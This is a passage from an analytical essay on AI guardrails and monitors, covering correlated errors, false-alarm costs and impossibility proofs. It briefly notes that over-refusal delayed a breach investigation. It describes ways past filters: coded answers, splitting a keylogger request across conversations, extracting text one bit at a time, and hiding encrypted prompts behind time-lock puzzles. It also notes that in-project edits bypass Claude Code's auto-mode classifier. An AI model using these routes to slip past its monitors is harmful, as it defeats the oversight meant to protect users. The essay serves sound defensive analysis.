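The easiest way to make a guardrail different from the model it checks is to use another company's model, but there is only weak evidence that this reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

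Their probes made many errors, however, so p₁p₂ was large and the correlation mattered less. In the chatbot example, where failures are rarer, lowering the correlation by the same 0.1 would reduce joint failures from 200 to about 140. Switching to a guardrail model from a different developer may therefore be worthwhile if it is about as accurate, but it will not make the errors independent.

Using different training data helped even less in one test. Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data. The correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other, and the number of shared errors did not change. But the two halves came from the same datasets, so they probably had the same kinds of gaps. Data from a different source might help more.

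The evidence is better for giving the layers different kinds of information. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of guardrails on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of a model. They set every guardrail and every pair to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that none could do better just by refusing more. A probe combined with a small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two classifiers did together.

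The researchers also measured how similarly pairs of guardrails ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The small classifier's ranking differed more from the probe's than from another classifier's, which suggests that the probe and the small classifier contribute different information. The lower number of successful attacks is stronger evidence of this, because two guardrails could rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few.

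Gorbett and colleagues, however, found that probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' written answers. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for two models' written answers, but almost entirely because each probe was more accurate. The two studies don't really conflict, because Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with probes, while Anthropic paired a probe with a classifier that reads the text. The benefit seems to come from mixing the two kinds of guardrail rather than from using probes.

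A guardrail can also have a different task from the model it checks. He and Yu have several language models from different families review each proposed change to a computer system. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles can veto a change. In 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the group approved 0.3%. The design combines more reviewers, different models, different roles and vetoes, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The safety figures also leave out ambiguous scenarios, where the agent and its reviewers are probably most likely to share a misunderstanding.

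### When a weaker guardrail is the better choice

Suppose a developer can replace the filter in the chatbot example, which misses 8% of all harmful requests, with one that misses 15%. The replacement's miss rate on an ordinary test is almost twice as high. But if its errors are independent of the chatbot's, it misses 15% of the chatbot's 500 failures, or 75, while the original filter misses 200. Any independent filter with a miss rate below 40% would be a better choice than the original.

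In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found a real case of this with guardrails for software agents. Yang tested 174 written rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. A judge based on Claude Opus missed 59 of the 560. The table compares two possible additions to that judge.

| Added guardrail | Misses among all 560 actions | Misses among the Opus judge's 59 misses |
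|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 75 (13.4%) | 7 (12%) |
| Claude Haiku judge | 59 (10.5%) | 29 (49%) |

The rules missed more of the dangerous actions overall, but they caught 52 of the Opus judge's 59 misses, while the Haiku judge caught 30. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the Claude judges about as much as they overlapped with each other.

These results probably make the rules look better than they are. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three test collections and added rules after misses on another. On the remaining collection, which covers cloud services that the rules were not written for, the rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions. On a collection from a different research team, the overlap between the rules and the judges was about midway between independence and the maximum possible. The rules clearly differed more from the judges than the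 judges did from each other, but no pairing of the rules with a judge passed Yang's statistical test for independence, which used limits set in advance.

Yang also added extra rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own misses by 20% when referring an action to a person counted as a miss. But the extra rules added nothing to any group of three judges, because they caught no dangerous action that all three had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet caught a few that groups of three judges had let through. A developer who chose between these two additions by their individual miss rates would have picked the extra rules, which made no difference.

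A guardrail that errs independently of the model can also be too weak to replace one that doesn't. If an independent filter missed 60% of the chatbot's failures, it would let 300 requests through, compared with 200 for the original filter. Using both filters might still help. If the independent filter caught 40% of the original's 200 misses, 120 would remain.

### The cost in false alarms

When either of two guardrails can block a request, differences between them that reduce the number of harmful requests both miss can also increase the number of harmless requests they block. Suppose each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. If they always flag the same ones, together they block 0.5%, but if their errors are independent, they block almost 1%.

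Combining safeguards can increase refusals of harmless requests more than separate tests predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried their seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The model alone refused 8. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 different requests were refused in at least one test. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that had been answered in every one of those tests. Some of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its input, so they can affect each other. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the complete system refused 398. Both sets were hard cases rather than ordinary traffic, but a system that refuses nearly all of them is hardly usable.

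Combining two scores before deciding, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier, can partly avoid this drawback, because a single threshold then controls the total number of refusals. Written rules usually give only a yes or no, so they are harder to combine this way.

A developer who can tolerate more false alarms could lower the filter's threshold instead of adding a second guardrail. In the chatbot example, this might catch many of the 600 requests that the filter misses but the chatbot refuses, and few of the 200 that get past both. The filter's miss rate would then fall a lot, but the number of successful harmful requests would hardly change. To choose between the two options, the developer should set both to the same total false alarm rate and count how many of the chatbot's own failures each one catches.

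## What can be proved about a guardrail

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input, which would be valuable against attackers who look for inputs nobody has tested. Engineers have such proofs for some safety monitors around machines, because equations describe how the machines move, but researchers have mostly proved what guardrails on text can't do.

### Rules that a program can decide

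A rule about outputs divides all possible texts into forbidden and permitted ones. The rule is decidable if some program, given any text, always finishes and correctly determines whether the text is forbidden, however long that takes. A ban on the word "idiot" is decidable because a program can search the whole text for the word.

Other rules are undecidable, which means that no such program can exist. The best-known undecidable question, which Alan Turing found in the 1930s, is whether a given program will ever finish. Running the program doesn't settle this, because one that is still running after a year may finish the next day.

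Suppose a checker always answered Turing's question correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the answer is "it finishes", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose a guardrail must block any program that would ever delete a company's reports. For any calculation, someone could write a program that runs it and then deletes the reports. That program deletes the reports only if the calculation finishes. A guardrail that judged all such programs correctly could therefore be used to answer Turing's question, which no program can do.

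In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to programs written by language models and concluded that no guardrail can reliably tell from a program's text whether its behaviour is permitted.

### The theorem of November 2026

Amer, Kinczel and Long prove a more general result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They assume that a model can produce any text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under this assumption, a perfect guardrail, meaning one with no misses and no false positives, is possible for any decidable rule and impossible for any undecidable one.

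Half of the proof is immediate. If a program can decide the rule, that program can serve as the guardrail.

For the other half, suppose a perfect guardrail exists and somebody wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. The guardrail examines a prompt and an output together, so this person first needs a prompt that leads to the text. They can find one by trying every prompt with every sequence of random choices until the model produces the text. The search may take a very long time, but it always ends, because the model can produce any text. Running the guardrail on that prompt and text then gives the right answer. The search and the guardrail together make a program that decides the rule, so an undecidable rule can't have a perfect guardrail.

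Every guardrail for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If one made only 40, its developer could add a list of those 40 texts with the correct verdicts and make it perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable rule. The same argument applies to any finite number of mistakes. A guardrail with no misses must therefore have infinitely many false positives. A language model used as a guardrail has the same limit, since it is also a program.

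Amer and colleagues also prove that if a rule forbids infinitely many texts, no program can check the code of every possible guardrail and correctly determine whether each one blocks all those texts. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular guardrail blocks them all.

### Wording and behaviour

Small changes to a rule can make it decidable or undecidable.

| What the rule forbids | Can a program decide it? |
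|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a list | Yes, by searching the text |
| Programs that delete a file in their first million steps | Yes, by running them for a million steps in isolation |
| Programs that would ever delete a file | No |
| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No |

A designer can often replace an undecidable rule with a decidable one, but the replacement may not prevent the same harm. For example, a program that waits a million and one steps before deleting a file complies with the rule in the second row. Similarly, the blocklists that removed harmless web pages and missed cruel sentences followed their rules exactly, but those rules were poorly matched to what their designers wanted.

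The theorem also has a version for harmful messages, but it concerns an imaginary recipient who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues caution that this version does not cover persuading people.

### Length limits, averages and attackers

Real chatbots' replies have a maximum length, so only finitely many are possible. In principle, a complete list of the forbidden replies would be a perfect guardrail. But if a model chooses from 100,000 tokens and stops after 100, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, and nobody could write that list. A shorter method might exist for a particular rule, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

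A guardrail that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any rule and any pattern of ordinary use, some guardrail has no misses and wrongly blocks fewer than, say, one output in a million. This guardrail allows the permitted texts from a long but finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. It isn't a practical design, because somebody would have to know which texts on the list are permitted, but it shows that the theorem sets no minimum on a guardrail's average error.

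A low average offers less comfort when some users are attackers. Let α be the chance that a given use is an attack, σ the chance that the attack gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ the least harm such an output does. Then

expected harm per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success does at least $1 million of damage, the expected harm is at least $10 per use, no matter how well the guardrail works on all other uses. This calculation applies to decidable rules too.

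Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) makes a broader claim, which got more attention in 2026. It argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that will defeat it, even for models with length limits. Vassilev's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), announced the proof as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems. Help Net Security (2026) repeated the claim in its headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

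The claim is too strong, because a single rule that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt can get past it. The proof shows that a checker can't verify certain true statements that every program able to produce a given prompt is longer than some number. But a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying such a statement. Vassilev's practical advice to search for new attacks and update the rules is sensible whether or not the theorem holds, since an attack on the old rules may fail against the new ones.

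### Monitors that can be exact

No guardrail can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a safety monitor doesn't have to predict this. It can let the program run, check each action against a list of deletion commands just before it happens, and stop the program if the action is on the list. If the program gets stuck in an endless calculation before reaching a deletion, the monitor never needs to act. It prevents every deletion and never stops a program that wasn't about to delete something.

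Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. A rule can therefore depend on earlier actions. For example, a monitor could forbid an agent from sending email after it has opened the payroll file, because the monitor can check this from a record of the agent's actions.

The guarantee requires a precise list of harmful actions and a monitor that sees every action and can stop it. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't meet the second requirement, because edits inside the project folder bypass its classifier.

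The guarantee also fails if the harm comes from text that the program delivers. Writing a file and emailing it are ordinary actions, so a monitor would have to judge the file's contents, which is the original problem again. If the file contains a program, a monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop its harmful actions when it runs. If it contains instructions for making a poison, there is no monitor to stop a reader from following them.

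### Codes and divided requests

Glukhov and colleagues' argument from Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they added an argument that works for short outputs. A model that follows instructions well can encode its answer, and an encoded description of tax fraud is as useful as a plain one to someone who can decode it.

If a guardrail checks only the output and has no information about which codes the user knows, any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one. The guardrail would have to block everything to guarantee that it stops coded answers. This doesn't conflict with Amer and colleagues' theorem, because their rules apply to fixed texts and not to how a particular reader interprets them.

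The argument is weaker in practice than it sounds. Someone who invents a code in which "Nice weather today" stands for a recipe must already have the recipe. A real attacker would need a general method such as encryption, and would usually have to ask for it in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't cover guardrails that check prompts and outputs together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

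Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts is harder to prevent. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. An attacker can ask in separate conversations for an email inviting people to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file. Each has innocent uses, and no single conversation reveals the plan. Even if a guardrail permitted only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", an attacker could still ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, which would take about 8,000 questions for 1,000 characters.

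This attack works only if the model follows instructions very closely and the guardrail lets strange questions through. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling who can access what. A company that sees 8,000 yes-or-no questions from one account has good reason to suspect an attack, even if each answer is harmless.

### Filters that have less time than the model

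A perfect guardrail may exist but need too much computing to be practical. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used tools from cryptography to study this problem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They considered a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects, as most do, and can't examine the model's internal workings.

An attacker can hide a message in the wording choices of an ordinary prompt. For example, starting with "Hi" can represent a 0 and starting with "Hello" a 1. If the attacker encrypts the message first, the choices look as random as anyone else's.

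The model needs a key to read the message, and the attacker supplies it as a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a common version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. With a starting number of 2 and n = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

The puzzle's author knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. The ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut is still fast with numbers hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

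A prompt can hide a harmful message in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so only the model can read the message. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, then for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

The model in the proof has to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds, which is not how an ordinary chatbot works. Ball and colleagues admit that this may seem contrived, but reply that security weaknesses often seem contrived until somebody uses them, as in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that took over $60 million. This is a fair warning, but the theorem shows only that no general recipe for fast filters will work for every model, not that the filter on any existing chatbot must fail.

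They prove a similar result for output filters, even those with more computing time than the model. In that proof, an output counts as harmful because of a hidden message that no efficient filter can read. Few everyday harms seem to work this way.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement has to be part of the model, because external filters can't guarantee safety. But a guardrail has a chance of catching the model's mistakes because it is separate from the model. Probes that read a model's activations are a compromise. These theorems don't cover them, because they use the model's internal workings, but they may also share more of its errors.

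### Formal verification of three classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to determine by proof whether particular classifiers catch everything in a defined region. They trained three toxicity classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Such a classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its last step computes a score as a linear probe does, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers and adding a constant. Kezins and colleagues recorded these lists for 10,000 texts labelled as harmful, treated each list as a point, and drew a box around the points, rotated to fit tightly. They then asked whether every point in the box scores above the classifier's threshold.

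The lowest score in the box is always at the corner where each number with a positive weight takes its smallest value and each number with a negative weight takes its largest. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box, and none of them needs to be checked separately.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 1. Four harmful texts are at (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4), so the box runs from 1 to 3 in one direction and from 0 to 4 in the other. The texts' totals are 1, 5, 5 and 1, which correspond to scores of at least 73%, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% catches all four. But the lowest-scoring corner of the box, (1, 4), has a total of 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which is a score of 27%.

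Kezins and colleagues call a point like this corner a safety hole. It is a list of numbers inside the box that the classifier would score as harmless. There may be no text that produces those numbers, and the researchers can't work backwards from them to find any.

All three classifiers had safety holes at both thresholds tested, even when the researchers replaced the single box with smaller boxes around clusters of texts. However, some of the 10,000 harmful texts themselves scored far below the thresholds. One scored 0.003 on the Llama classifier, whose threshold was 0.80. A box around all the texts was therefore certain to contain a hole, and running the classifiers on the texts would have revealed the failure.

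The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test. Its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 3%, or 300 in 10,000, so the later misses aren't surprising.

The boxes were also a rough definition of harm. Llama's single box contained only 23% of new harmful texts, so even a proof that it had no holes would not have covered the rest. GPT-2's box also contained many harmless texts, which should get a low score.

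The researchers also fitted bell-shaped clouds of points to the harmful texts and calculated what share of each cloud scored above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts, up from 6. The percentages describe the fitted clouds, so their accuracy for harmful texts depends on how well the clouds match those texts.

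Kezins and colleagues conclude that current guardrail classifiers lack strict guarantees. That is probably true, but their experiment covers only toxicity and only the last step of each classifier, and it includes no commercial product. It also does not estimate how often a deployed guardrail fails. The method would be more useful if it produced a positive result for a well-chosen region, because that result would cover points that nobody had tested.

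### What developers can promise

Amer and colleagues think it is an ethical failure to promise a perfect guardrail, and a moral failure to use either the promise or its impossibility to avoid responsibility. If a law or contract forbids a system from ever producing output with a certain meaning or effect, nobody can guarantee compliance by inspecting outputs. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, along with the use and the attackers it applies to.

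A hospital might, for example, require that a chatbot's filter miss at most 2% of the dangerous dosage advice in an agreed test and wrongly block at most 0.5% of ordinary answers. The hospital would also name the people who review mistakes. Amer and colleagues insist that these people need enough information, time and authority to change the rules or suspend the system. This excludes anyone who only clicks "approve" or whose main function is to take the blame.

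They also argue that extra blocking isn't automatically safe, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy. They offer this as a possibility, but in one real case, refusals delayed Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in.

Even perfect enforcement can't settle what a rule should permit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker, both with less computing power or information than the AI. It proves that helping the defender through public advice involves a trade-off. A security firm and a thief who ask the same question about a bank's defences are in roughly this position. Giving advice privately to vetted users changes the problem but adds the work of vetting.

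Some critics object to the word "guardrail". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a report from its Centre for Assuring Autonomy, suggests that the idea may be too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risks. Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, debate in *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) whether the word helps clients understand safety or gives them false confidence. The argument against the word is that a roadside barrier, unlike an AI guardrail, is solid and fairly predictable, and people can usually see where it has failed.

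The comparison is better than these critics allow, if people remember that road barriers have limits. Engineers test a barrier with vehicles of a given weight, speed and angle, and a heavy lorry can go through one designed for cars. A stated error rate would give a model's guardrail a similar rating. The comparison fails mainly for attackers, who look for a guardrail's weakest point and tell others about it, which drivers don't normally do.

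Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is more pessimistic. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he repeats his 2024 view that virtually any guardrail risks being too restrictive or too permissive, and that none has yet achieved the right balance. He concludes that society must either curtail language models until a better technology exists or live with the consequences.

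Defenders of guardrails answer that imperfect layers still reduce harm. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks in one collection, but they would still fail by Marcus's standard. The balance he describes also isn't fixed, since Anthropic stopped more attacks without more refusals by pairing a probe with a small classifier.

This defence assumes that people don't become less careful because a guardrail is there. The hospital staff at Yakima ruled out an overdose partly because they trusted the manufacturer's claims about the Therac-25.
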